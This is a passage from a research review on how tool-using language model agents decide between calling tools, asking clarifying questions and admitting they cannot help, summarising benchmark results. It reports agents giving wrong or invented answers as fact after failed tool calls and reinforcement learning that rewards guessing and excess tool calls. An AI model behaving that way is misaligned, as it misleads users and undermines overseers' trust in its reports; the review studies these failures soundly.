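The last two rates may overstate how often users would be misled. The definition of fabrication includes repeating the tool's unusable output as the answer, so "The balance is [REDACTED]" can count as dishonest although few users would mistake it for a balance. The table doesn't separate such answers from invented ones like "The current balance is $4,182.30", which are far more dangerous.

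One version of the prompt required the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" on a line before its answer, to show whether the lookup had worked. This cut the share of dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.87%. The model could evidently detect most of these failures when it had to check for them.

An incomplete result is harder to recognise when nothing in it looks wrong. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and made chosen tool calls fail. An agent could still reach the answer to each task by retrying or using a different tool. The table covers 2,100 runs with a planned fault.

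| Agent | Correct | Honest failure or no answer | Wrong answer given as fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek V4 but presented a wrong answer as fact more than three times as often. An agent's recovery rate is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will admit that it cannot meet a request.

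Across the four agents, 38.3% of runs with partial data ended in a wrong answer, compared with 15.3% of runs in which the system denied permission to read a file. After a denial, 78.1% of runs ended in an honest failure. In one run with partial data, the agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call such answers fabrications, but this agent added up its numbers correctly and mistakenly treated the table as complete.

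The 38.3% probably understates the danger, because in 84 of the 307 runs where this fault occurred it didn't actually change the tool's result.

In Sethi and colleagues' test, a result cut off before the requested value caused few dishonest replies, whereas half a table caused many wrong answers here. A missing value is evident from the result, but half a table can look complete. A model can't report a failure that its input doesn't reveal, so the tool should return the number of rows it found, or the surrounding software should check. Kaynar and colleagues tried the second approach, using a stronger model to watch for errors and code to compare final answers with the tools' outputs. The share of wrong answers given as fact fell from 17.3% to 10.8%, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%.

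### What a person can repair

If the assistant can't finish a task alone, it could ask a person for help. Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models*, tested when this works. Their benchmark, Fail-TaLMs, has 575 complete requests with all the necessary tools, 599 with a key detail removed and 575 with a necessary tool removed. They split the missing tools into those an ordinary person could easily replace, such as one that tells a joke, and those a person could not, such as a rocket simulator.

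The models could call a person as they would any other tool. The table shows the share of requests each model solved without and with this option, followed by how often it used the option.

| Request | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Asked for help | GPT-4o | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, all tools present | 67% | – | 68% | – |
| Missing detail | 31% → 61% | 61% | 36% → 61% | 58% |
| Missing tool, person can replace it | 41% → 43% | 19% | 44% → 45% | 15% |
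| Missing tool, person cannot replace it | 9% → 7% | 27% | 11% → 10% | 9% |

With help, the model handled requests with a missing detail almost as well as complete ones. The user already has the information the model needs. If a user asks to have "my name" translated into another language, they can give the name in one short reply, and the translation tool can then translate it.

When a tool is missing, the model needs someone to do the tool's work, which few people can do if the tool simulates a rocket launch. People could have helped with the easier tools, but the models seldom asked. The models also solved over 40% of these requests without help, probably because they can tell a joke or add two small numbers themselves.

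Before each task, the researchers also asked the models whether they had the right tools. When a tool that no person could replace was missing, Claude answered "no" or "I don't know" 85% of the time, while GPT-4o did so 9% of the time. Yet GPT-4o solved slightly more of these requests. The graders checked only whether the reply solved the request, so an honest "I can't" failed just like an invented answer, and Claude got no credit for its better judgement. The models are all from 2024, and newer ones probably ask for help more readily, but asking doesn't help when the user can't do the missing tool's job, such as simulating a rocket.

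### Searching for answers that do not exist

An assistant with a search tool can always try one more search, which may make it less likely to admit that a question has no answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, a study from Apple and Duke University, tested this with 1,188 questions, half of them answerable. The researchers matched the two halves for length and subject so that models couldn't tell them apart by style.

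The unanswerable questions come in three types. Some have answers that nobody knows, such as "Who won the 2030 football World Cup?" Others have a false premise, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?" The rest leave out necessary context, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state. The study counts any reply that withholds a direct answer as correct abstention. This includes a clarifying question, which is the best reply to the Georgia question.

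With search, the average accuracy of nine models on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but their rate of correct abstention on unanswerable questions fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. The paper's figures for these changes, 24.0% and 12.8%, are relative. In percentage points, the changes are 13.3 and 7.0.

One small model accounts for most of the loss. Correct abstention by Hermes 3 3B fell from 60.8% to 27.5%, while the average for the other eight models fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%. The effect on those eight also depended on the type of question:

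| Type of unanswerable question | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | 63.1% | 63.5% |
| False premise | 67.8% | 64.1% |
| Missing context | 27.1% | 23.2% |

On average, search did not make these eight models more likely to answer unknowable questions. It did make them somewhat worse at spotting false premises and missing context, perhaps because search results can look like an answer even when the question is flawed. For example, a search for "capital of Georgia" returns pages about Tbilisi or Atlanta.

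### The cost of a correct response

To measure wasted effort, the researchers introduced *tokens per correctness* (TPC). For question $q$, let $g_q$ be the number of tokens the model writes, $x_q$ the number it reads and $s_q$ the number of searches. Then

$$\text{TPC} = \frac{\sum_q \left(g_q + 0.25\,x_q + 500\,s_q\right)}{\text{number of correct responses}}$$

TPC is the total cost of a model's responses divided by the number that are correct, counting both right answers and correct abstentions. Costs are weighted by typical prices, so one search costs as much as writing 500 tokens, and reading a token costs a quarter as much as writing one. Suppose a model answers ten questions, and for each it writes 200 tokens, reads 1,000 and searches once. Each question costs 200 + 250 + 500 = 950. If the model gets six right, its TPC is 9,500 divided by 6, or about 1,583. In the study, search doubled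 the average TPC from 382 to 765.

TPC is useful only alongside the two accuracy figures, because a model can have a low TPC without answering any questions. Half the questions are unanswerable, so a model that always replied "I don't know" would be right half the time. If each reply cost 20, its TPC would be 40, lower than any in the study. Of the models tested, Hermes 3 3B without search had the lowest overall TPC, 133, but it answered only 35% of the answerable questions correctly.

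Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o4-mini from low to high had little effect. Its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 74.1% to 74.6%, and its rate of correct abstention on unanswerable ones fell from 46.6% to 45.4%. With 594 questions of each kind, those changes amount to about three and seven questions, which could easily be chance.

The TPC nearly tripled, from 517 to 1,492, and the researchers suggest that deeper reasoning may encourage models to search too much. But the increase works out at about 580 per question, which could be either one more search or 580 more tokens of reasoning, because TPC adds the two together.

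### Evidence that there is no answer

Search results can help a model abstain if they indicate that no answer exists. The study sorted the pages retrieved for unanswerable questions into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there was none. Six models abstained correctly only 16% to 20% of the time when all the pages seemed to support an answer, but 89% to 99% of the time when all the pages indicated there was none. Pages indicating that there was no answer made up only 13% to 22% of the results, since people mostly write about things that are known.

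This comparison probably overstates the effect of the pages, because a model may already know that a famous problem is unsolved before its search finds pages saying so. In a more direct test, the researchers added ten invented pages for every question, each indicating that the question had no answer. Average correct abstention rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%. The researchers suggest that the search tool often ranked these pages too low for the models to see them, so the true effect may lie between the two results.

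Showing the models examples of good abstention in the prompt raised correct abstention more, to 63.4%, but lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 71.4% to 69.6%.

Earlier turns in a conversation also affect whether a model abstains. GPT-4o mini became less likely to abstain on an unanswerable question after a series of answerable ones. Its abstention rate stayed steady or rose slightly when the earlier questions were unanswerable.

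The over-searching results come from models released in 2024 and 2025. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) provides some evidence on newer open models and finds that the conversation so far strongly influences abstention. In some tests, the model had already seen a claim about the answer, either in its own confident earlier reply or from an insistent user. With neutral search results, the confident earlier reply lowered Gemma's abstention rate by 32 percentage points. An insistent user raised the rate by 41 points for gpt-oss and 21 for Qwen3.5, but barely changed Gemma's. Nemotron almost never abstained under any wording.

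The increases don't necessarily mean that pressure makes models more careful, because the insistent user asked the model to confirm the claim, and "I can't confirm that" counts as abstention. Gemma's drop is more worrying for long tasks, where an agent that confidently states a guess may later treat it as settled.

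## Instructions, and signals read from inside the model

The simplest way to change how a model chooses between the four responses is to tell it what to do. OpenAI does this for all its models in the Model Spec, a public document on how they should behave, and developers can add their own instructions, such as "use the search tool sparingly". Researchers have also tried reading from a model's hidden states whether it needs a tool, and changing those states to push it towards a particular response.

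### What OpenAI asks of its models

In the May 2024 *Model Spec*, an "interactive" setting, on by default, made the assistant chatty and had it ask clarifying questions. Developers could turn it off. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) no longer lists this setting. Instead, the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask "as appropriate". As an example of what can go wrong, OpenAI describes an assistant that deletes all the files when asked to "clean up my desktop".

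This default is easy to override. Thezvi's blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules of the February 2025 version with their strength. "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" is a guideline, the weakest kind of rule, which hints in the context can override. If a developer describes an overnight job with nobody watching, the assistant may therefore stop asking questions, even if the developer never mentioned them. The rule against lying is one level stronger, and only an explicit instruction can override it.

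The assistant may also have nobody to ask. OpenAI points out that the assistant can't tell whether a developer's application has a separate user, and some applications feed its output straight into other software.

OpenAI wants its models to work more independently on long tasks. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, describes a model that is "expected to fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects". OpenAI added two principles for agents in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. An agent should stay within a scope the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, and it should prefer reversible actions and disclose irreversible ones. By these rules, the school assistant could choose an email's subject line itself but should confirm which parent gets a disciplinary letter. That fits the earlier rule for weighing a question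 against a guess, because a mistake the user can undo does little harm.

The same release notes describe GPT-5.4 Thinking, from March 2026, as needing "less back and forth". The model can show its plan at the start so the user can correct it while it works. It thus states an assumption instead of asking a question, which only helps if the user is watching.

In most cases, OpenAI lets the assistant decide whether to use tools and which ones. Under the October 2025 version of its guidelines, an assistant that can't carry out an instruction should say so and then attempt the rest. For example, if a user asks for Tom Becker's ID and maths grade and the assistant can get only the ID, it should give the ID and explain that it can't get the grade. This works when the parts of a request are independent, but it is bad advice for the contradictory flight request in AgentAbstain, where doing the possible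 half left the user with no flight. There the assistant would have to put the principle on irreversible actions first. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how to handle false premises.

The Model Spec is a target, and OpenAI's models don't fully meet it. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reports overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These scores also cover tone and personality, among other things, so a model could score well and still ask too few questions.

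### Telling a model to use tools less

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* tests how well short instructions control the choice between a tool call and a direct answer. Its benchmark, When2Tool, has 18 simulated environments, six for each of three kinds of need:

| Kind of need | Easy example | Hard example |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model compute this? | 20 + 20 | A product of two numbers with 11 and 12 digits |
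| Does it know this? | The capital of France | The "coolant class" of an invented task force |
| Can it follow every step reliably? | The output of `print(len('hello'))` | The output of a loop that runs 111 times |

The 18 environments each have 50 test tasks at each of three levels (easy, medium and hard), for 2,700 in total. Tasks take a single step in 15 environments and three steps in the other three, with each step using the previous result. The test covered six open models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. Without tools, they solved on average 69% of the easy tasks, 54% of the medium ones and 16% of the hard ones. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, solved only 37% of the easy tasks without tools, and many of its tool calls on those tasks were therefore justified.

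Llama 3.3 70B's tool use is harder to justify, because the model could solve about three quarters of the easy tasks without tools. It made 1,482 calls on the 750 single-step tasks. One call is enough in every single-step environment except document search, which takes two, so a model that used tools on all 750 tasks would have needed only 800 calls. Llama's other 682 or so were extra calls within a task, a form of overuse that researchers miss if they record only whether a model called a tool.

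The researchers then varied the instruction. Telling the models to use tools "only if necessary" cut calls by only about 4%. Telling them that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly cut calls much more. When tools were banned outright, the models still made about 45% as many calls as with no instruction.

To see what the savings cost, the researchers divide the change in accuracy by the number of calls saved:

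$$\text{cost per saved call} = \frac{\Delta\text{Acc}}{-\Delta\text{TC}}$$

Here $\Delta\text{Acc}$ is the change in accuracy in percentage points and $\Delta\text{TC}$ is the change in calls per task. For Qwen3-4B under the "sparingly" instruction, the result is −17.3 on easy tasks and −42.4 on hard ones. The model therefore gave about 17 fewer correct answers for every 100 calls it saved on easy tasks, and about 42 fewer on hard ones.

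Some difference is inevitable, because skipping a call does more harm when the model needs the tool. Where the model cuts calls matters more. Averaged over the six models, the instruction removed 0.55 calls per easy task and 0.35 per hard one. The models cut more calls where tools mattered less, but they also dropped many that they needed.

The researchers conclude that prompts reduce calls indiscriminately, but this depends heavily on the model. In the next table, the "sparingly" columns compare that instruction with no instruction on the 2,250 single-step tasks, and the probe columns give results for the method described below.

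| Model | Accuracy, no instruction | "Sparingly": accuracy | "Sparingly": calls | Probe: accuracy | Probe: calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.2% | −18.0 points | about −40% | +0.1 points | −21% |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2% | −18.5 | −77% | −0.7 | −38% |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.7% | −16.3 | −54% | −1.3 | −45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.1% | −0.8 | −20% | −4.0 | −52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5% | +2.0 | −23% | −9.8 | −36% |
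| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.1% | +1.1 | −22% | +5.2 | −34% |

The instruction worked very badly for the three smaller Qwen models. For the largest Qwen and both Llama models, it removed about a fifth of the calls with almost no loss of accuracy, and the Llama models even became slightly more accurate. A developer should test such an instruction on the model they are using before rejecting the instruction.

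### Asking for reasoning first

The researchers also had the models reason about whether they needed a tool before acting. With this step, Qwen3-14B lost 6.6 correct answers per 100 saved calls on easy tasks, down from 14.9. On hard tasks, it still lost 34.7.

Adding a reasoning step almost entirely stopped the Llama models from calling tools. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 83.1% to 47.9% for Llama 3.3 70B. The models wrote that they would use a tool but then failed to produce a valid call. This is a formatting failure, so the drop in accuracy is weak evidence about whether reasoning improves a model's judgement. A developer who adds a reasoning step should at least check that the model still produces valid calls.

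On three-step tasks, reasoning raised the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, from 21.2% to 55.7% correct and cut its calls from 1,180 to 345.

### Reading need before the reply begins

If instructions are too blunt, the software around a model could decide task by task whether to use a tool. The researchers labelled 900 training tasks by whether each model failed them without tools. They then trained a linear probe on the model's hidden states at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probe takes the hidden states from all layers together and outputs a probability $p$ that the model needs a tool.

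They score it by AUROC, as Wu and colleagues did with their need estimators. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The six models scored from 0.89 to 0.96 on the test tasks. With only 90 training tasks, the scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.89.

The method built on this probe, Probe&Prefill, writes the first sentence of the model's reply. If $p$ is below a threshold $\tau$, the reply begins "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it begins "I need to use a tool for this question." The model then continues the reply and can still do the opposite. Raising $\tau$ makes the model skip more calls, so a developer can adjust the balance gradually, which the five instructions didn't allow. The probe adds less than a millisecond per task. It needs access to the hidden states, so a developer who uses a closed model through an API can't add it.

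With $\tau$ at 0.5, calls fell by 38% on average and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The "sparingly" instruction reduced calls by about as much but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points.

Fine-tuning on the same 900 tasks raised the accuracy of the three models tested by two to three points, but only Qwen3-1.7B made clearly fewer calls.

### What the average leaves out

The 1.7-point loss is an average of results ranging from a loss of 9.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B to a gain of 5.2 points for Llama 3.3 70B. Without Llama 3.3 70B, the average loss would be 3.1 points.

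The probe's decisions can't explain most of that gain. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 switches many replies from the "I need to use a tool" opening to the other one. For Qwen3-4B, this cut the number of calls from 2,216 to 657. For Llama 3.3 70B, it cut them only from 2,976 to 2,804, and accuracy stayed between 88% and 89%. Which sentence Llama got made little difference, so the gain may have come from starting the reply with any such sentence.

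The researchers also tried forcing the format by starting the model's response as either a tool call or a final answer. This did control whether Llama 3.3 70B called a tool, but at a threshold of 0.5 its accuracy fell to 56%.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the plain instruction worked better than the probe. Told to use tools sparingly, the model got 81.4% right with 2,868 calls, while the most accurate version of the probe got 79.9% right with 3,561 calls. This contradicts the paper's statement that its method beats every instruction on all the models. The probe's advantage is much clearer on the Qwen models, especially the three smaller ones, where the instruction lowered accuracy so much.

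The comparison on three-step tasks also changes when all the instructions are included. With its best threshold, the probe cut Qwen3-4B's calls by 75%, from 1,719 to 437, and raised accuracy from 82.1% to 85.3%. The paper compares this with the most accurate baseline that saved at least a fifth of the calls, which made 636 calls. But with the "sparingly" instruction, the model made only 83 calls and got 83.6% right. When told not to use tools at all, it made 13 calls and still got 75.9% right, so it could do most of these tasks by itself.

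The probe helped the Llama models here by making them call tools more often. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 40.2% to 60.2%, with about a third more calls.

### Whether the models "already know"

The paper's title claims that models overuse tools because they fail to act on information they already have about whether they need one. But the When2Tool probe, like those of Cheng and colleagues, may only detect how hard a task looks.

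The researchers tested part of this objection on Qwen3-4B by training a second probe to separate easy tasks from hard ones, without using the model's own successes and failures. At a threshold of 0.7, it reached 82.2% accuracy with 0.47 calls per task, while the original probe reached 84.8% with 0.46. Training on this particular model's successes and failures therefore added two or three points of accuracy, but difficulty alone was enough for much of the reduction in calls. The second probe also had a third fewer training tasks and no medium ones, which may account for some of the gap. The researchers say they haven't shown that the original probe is independent of surface signs of difficulty.

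The probe also ranks tasks well within each level, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.91 on medium tasks, so it detects more than the three levels. But each level mixes 15 kinds of task, and a model may handle prime numbers well and hash functions badly, so a probe that detected only the kind of task could score well above 0.5 within a level.

A test on unfamiliar kinds of task would help to rule this out. The researchers trained probes on three of the five environments in each category, and these probes worked almost as well. But the researchers tested them on all five, so familiar environments made up 60% of the test.

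Hard factual questions in When2Tool have another obvious cue, because they ask about invented things such as the "Accord of Velmorath". A model may represent that name as unfamiliar, which would be useful self-knowledge, but real questions seldom contain such a clear cue. On six sets of real questions, probes trained on similar questions had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84, and the When2Tool probe, used without retraining, had 0.67 to 0.80. Cheng and colleagues also found a weaker signal on factual questions than on arithmetic, and the need estimators of Wu and colleagues did no better on search tasks.

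In another experiment, the researchers asked Qwen3-4B whether it could solve each task without tools and used the probability of "No" in place of the probe. At about 0.76 calls per task, this gave 87.1% accuracy, against 90.4% for the probe. A direct question therefore recovers much of the same information, at least in this model, which weakens the idea that the model can't express the information the probe reads.

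A more decisive test would use one model's hidden states to predict another model's failures. If that worked as well as predicting the first model's own failures, the signal would mostly describe the task rather than the model's ability. The distinction matters little for saving tool calls while the tasks resemble those used in training. It matters more when the tasks change, because how hard a question looks may then be a poor guide to whether the model can answer it.

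### Fewer searches on real questions

The researchers gave Qwen3-4B a search tool on the same six sets of real questions. On one set, 2WikiMultihopQA, the probe cut searches by 56% and accuracy rose from 36.4% to 39.2%. On HotpotQA, it cut searches by 50% and accuracy rose from 26.0% to 28.8%. On Natural Questions, it cut searches by only 6% and accuracy fell by 2.8 points.

Most of the large savings were available without a probe. Oddly, the instruction that made tool use mandatory also halved the number of searches:

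| Questions (250 in each set) | No instruction | "Tool use is mandatory" | Probe, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 26.0%, 802 searches | 26.0%, 367 searches | 28.8%, 404 searches |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 36.4%, 670 searches | 36.0%, 312 searches | 39.2%, 297 searches |

Perhaps the model searched once or twice because it had to and then answered, instead of searching repeatedly. The paper's summary omits this comparison because it sets the probe against the most accurate instruction on each set, not the one that led to the fewest searches. The probe's remaining advantage is seven or eight questions out of 250, at a threshold chosen from five after the results were known, so it could be due to chance.

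### Steering between calling, asking and declining

In RealControlBench, Cai and colleagues used steering to push models towards calling a tool, asking a clarifying question or saying they could not help. Steering changes a model's hidden states directly, which Probe&Prefill does not do.

They built 8,100 pairs of replies from When2Call's training data. Both replies in a pair answer the same request with the same tools, but only one gives the target response, such as a question. The simplest method averages the difference between the hidden states of the two replies, $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$, over $N$ pairs, and adds the result to the model's hidden state $h$ as it writes:

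$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right), \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. The other methods find the direction $v$ differently, for example from the weights of a probe, or change only selected parts of the model.

In one published case, a user asked about a stock without naming it, and Qwen3-8B looked up Apple. When steered towards asking questions, the model asked which stock the user meant, then looked up Tesla after the user replied.

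The researchers compared steering against an instruction that described the target response. The table shows the best steering result in each column, so the three steering figures in a row can come from different methods.

| Model | Method | First response right | First response and follow-up call right | Long conversation right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Neither | 32.0% | 13.0% | 8.3% |
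| | Instruction | 40.5% | 24.5% | 9.5% |
| | Best steering | 42.0% | 18.3% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Neither | 25.7% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| | Instruction | 41.0% | 20.8% | 4.7% |
| | Best steering | 29.2% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Neither | 38.7% | 20.5% | 0.5% |
| | Instruction | 65.7% | 45.3% | 1.0% |
| | Best steering | 46.3% | 26.5% | 1.2% |

The researchers chose the target to match each request, so someone already had to know whether the model should call a tool, ask a question or decline. The experiment tests whether a model can be pushed into the right response, but an assistant would need a separate way to choose the target before it could use the technique. Even with the target chosen for them, two of the three models gave an acceptable first response less than half the time. Some of these failures may be grading errors, since the judge was Qwen3-8B, a small model and one of the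 three being tested.

Steering was most disappointing on the follow-up. For Qwen3-8B, the steering method with the best first responses got nine more of the 600 right than the instruction did. But it got both steps right in only 65 of 400 cases, against 98 for the instruction. One likely reason is that the steering stayed on after the user had supplied the missing detail, when the model should have stopped asking and made the call. An instruction also stays in the conversation, but a model can read it together with the user's answer. An obvious next test would be to switch the steering off after the model asks its question.

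In the long conversations, the best steering method beat the instruction on all three models, by 14 conversations out of 600 for Llama, six for Qwen and one for Gemma. The researchers tried several steering methods but only one instruction, so steering had more chances to come out ahead. On every model, over 89% of the conversations still failed.

Steering can also damage other abilities. When the researchers used it to shorten Llama's reasoning on maths problems, one method cut the length by 19% but lowered accuracy from 50.6% to 30.6%. Telling the model to be brief cut the length by 30%, with accuracy at 47.2%.

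RealControlBench also shows that a probe can be accurate without being useful for steering. One method trains a probe on each of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, and steers the model through the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. For the instruction to end every reply with "Hope this helps!", the probes on 650 heads were perfect on a set of 40 examples, but steering through the selected heads never produced the sentence. The probes may have detected the wording of the instruction rather than whatever makes the model follow it.

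Cheng and colleagues had much more success steering along a "call" direction, but they only had to change whether the model called a tool. Cai and colleagues also required a sensible question or a valid call.

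## Training models to choose better

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind the higher scores more likely. Training gives the model no incentive to learn anything that doesn't affect the score. If the score depends only on the final answer, a guess scores at least as well as admitting inability, and extra tool calls don't lower the score.

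### What a score for correct answers encourages

Suppose the school assistant has to give Tom Becker's maths grade, which is one of five letters, and no tool can look it up. It also has to give Tom's ID, which takes one lookup. The table shows the assistant's average reward under two scoring rules.

| Task | Response | Correct answers earn 1 point | Wrong answers also lose 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
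| Grade | Guess a letter | 0.20 | −2.20 |
| Grade | Say it cannot look up grades | 0 | 0 |
| ID | Answer correctly after one lookup | 1 | 1 |
| ID | Answer correctly after four lookups | 1 | 1 |

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that under the first rule "I don't know" is never the best reply, however unsure the model is. Any answer with some chance of being right has a positive average score, while "I don't know" always scores zero. A clarifying question also scores zero, unless the test includes someone who answers it. Of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Giving the model a search tool doesn't remove the problem, because when the search fails, guessing still has a higher average score than "I don't know".

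They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and charging $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $p$ then earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. The last column of the table uses a threshold of 75%, for which the penalty is 3. (The paper lists the penalty for 75% as 2, but that would put the threshold at two thirds.)

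The proof describes an ideal test-taker. Kalai and colleagues also argue that real models make things up because developers optimise them for such tests, but the proof doesn't establish this. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and extends it to reward models, which score replies during training. If a reward model scores long, confident replies higher than accurate ones, training will produce detailed fabrications.

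The penalty also addresses only part of the four-way choice. It gives a good clarifying question the same score of zero as "I don't know", and it does nothing about the three wasted lookups in the last row of the table.

Training on correct answers alone can lead models to make many more tool calls. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that it raised the number of tool-call turns per question from 2.2 to 6.8 in Qwen2.5-7B. The paper also estimates the most calls a model should reasonably need to reach a correct answer, and the trained models consistently exceeded that number.

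But more tool calls don't always mean overuse. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a model's calls from below one per attempt to about one, and its accuracy on a number puzzle also rose, so the model had probably been using its tool too little before.

Rewarding tool use directly is riskier. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tested a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used an image-zooming tool. The model then called the tool more often, both on questions where the tool could help and on questions the model could already answer without it, where a call could only do harm.

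### Learning from right and wrong replies

Developers can also train models on examples of the right response. Ross and colleagues tried two ways with the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Mistral-NeMo-Minitron. In fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate correct replies. Preference training uses a right and a wrong reply to the same request, and raises the probability of the right one relative to the wrong one.

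The researchers built 6,000 fine-tuning examples, split evenly between tool calls, clarifying questions and admissions of inability. The requests and tools came from a different source than those in the When2Call test, but the same model, Mixtral, rewrote the requests and wrote the replies. For preference training, they paired each correct reply with a randomly chosen reply of a wrong type. These pairs made up half of the preference data. In the other half, both replies were tool calls, but one had missing or incorrect inputs or left out a necessary call.

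The next table compares both versions of the 8B model with a baseline trained only on existing tool-use data. The second row gives accuracy on ordinary tool calls from the Berkeley leaderboard, and the other rows come from When2Call.

| | Baseline | Fine-tuning | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called a tool when none existed | 19% | 7.0% | 1.2% |
| Ordinary tool calls correct | 62.2% | 57.5% | 62.5% |
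| Called when a call was right (of 1,295) | 1,261 | 1,143 | 992 |
| Asked a needless question instead | 20 | 132 | 148 |
| Wrongly said it could not help instead | 7 | 9 | 138 |
| Asked when a question was right (of 1,062) | 288 | 752 | 681 |
| Said it could not help when that was right (of 1,295) | 218 | 520 | 850 |

Ross and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning made their models somewhat too cautious and that preference training struck a better balance. The first two rows support this for the 8B model. For the 4B model, preference training still lowered accuracy on ordinary calls from 57.9% to 54.0%, but fine-tuning lowered it more, to 51.7%.

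The other rows show a much larger drawback. After preference training, the 8B model made only 77% of the calls it should have made on When2Call, down from 97%. Compared with fine-tuning, the model correctly said it couldn't help 330 more times, but it made 151 fewer correct calls and asked 71 fewer correct questions, for a net gain of 108 items out of 3,652.

The multiple-choice scoring may explain why the model skipped so many calls on one test while its accuracy on the other held steady. Mixtral wrote the non-call replies in both the training data and the test, so training may have made those wordings more probable than they would be in free writing. Another possible reason is that the pairs of good and bad tool calls made the remaining calls more accurate, which would offset some of the missed ones on the Berkeley test. A confusion matrix based on the model's own replies would help settle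 this, but the paper doesn't include one.

The balance of the training data also matters. Ross and colleagues tried a simpler method, pairing tools at random with unrelated requests that needed no tool. This improved the 4B model's When2Call results but made it call tools too rarely. Their best fine-tuning mix had two examples with a tool call for every one in which the assistant asked a question or said it could not help.

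*Toward Effective Tool-Integrated Reasoning via Self-Evolved Preference Learning* (Chen, Dong and Dou, 2026) also uses preference training to try to correct both too many tool calls and too few.

### Rewarding questions that find a gap

The HiL-Bench researchers at Scale Labs used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen3 32B to ask about missing information. They couldn't easily train on Ask-F1 itself, which gives one number at the end of a task and doesn't show which questions were good. Instead, each question earned 0.3 if it hit a gap and lost 0.1 if it was irrelevant or repeated an earlier one. At the end, the model also received the share of gaps it had found. If a task has four gaps and the model asks five questions, three of which each find a new gap, its reward is

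$$3 \times 0.3 - 2 \times 0.1 + \tfrac{3}{4} = 1.45$$

This reward penalizes bad questions only lightly. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one is worth 0.55 in total, so asking a question raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding one. A model that asked 50 questions to find four of five gaps would still lose points overall.

The researchers trained separate models on database and software tasks, with 120 tasks for training and 30 for testing in each domain. The Ask-F1 gains reported earlier, 28 points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks, are for models tested in the domain they were trained on. Precision and recall both rose, and so did the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts, although the reward did not depend on whether the solution worked.

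Training on one domain also improved Ask-F1 on the other, by a smaller amount. The researchers conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it cannot resolve, rather than habits specific to databases or software. The transfer makes it unlikely that habits like "ask what counts as overcrowded" explain all of the gain. But both domains use the same ask_human tool and the same judge, and tasks in both have three to five gaps. A model that learned only to expect several gaps and ask narrow questions about them would improve on both.

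All the training tasks were missing information, so the model never had to learn when to act on a clear request without asking a question. Testing it on the original, complete versions of the same tasks would show whether it now asks needless questions. The test sets are also small. With 30 tasks, each one changes the share solved by 3.3 percentage points.

### Rewarding what a question reveals

HiL-Bench's reward needs a list of planted gaps. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* instead rewards a question for making the user's true goal easier to predict. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, as a clarifier that works alongside a separate agent. After each tool call, the clarifier either asks the user a question or stays silent.

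Suppose the user wants to send a report to Mr Becker's work address but hasn't said which address. Before any question, a description of that goal is only moderately probable under the model. If the clarifier asks "Home or work?" and the user says "work", it becomes more probable. With $g$ the text of the true goal, $L$ its length in tokens, $x$ the conversation so far, $q$ the question and $a$ the answer, the reward is

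$$R = \frac{1}{L}\log P(g \mid x, q, a) - \frac{1}{L}\log P(g \mid x)$$

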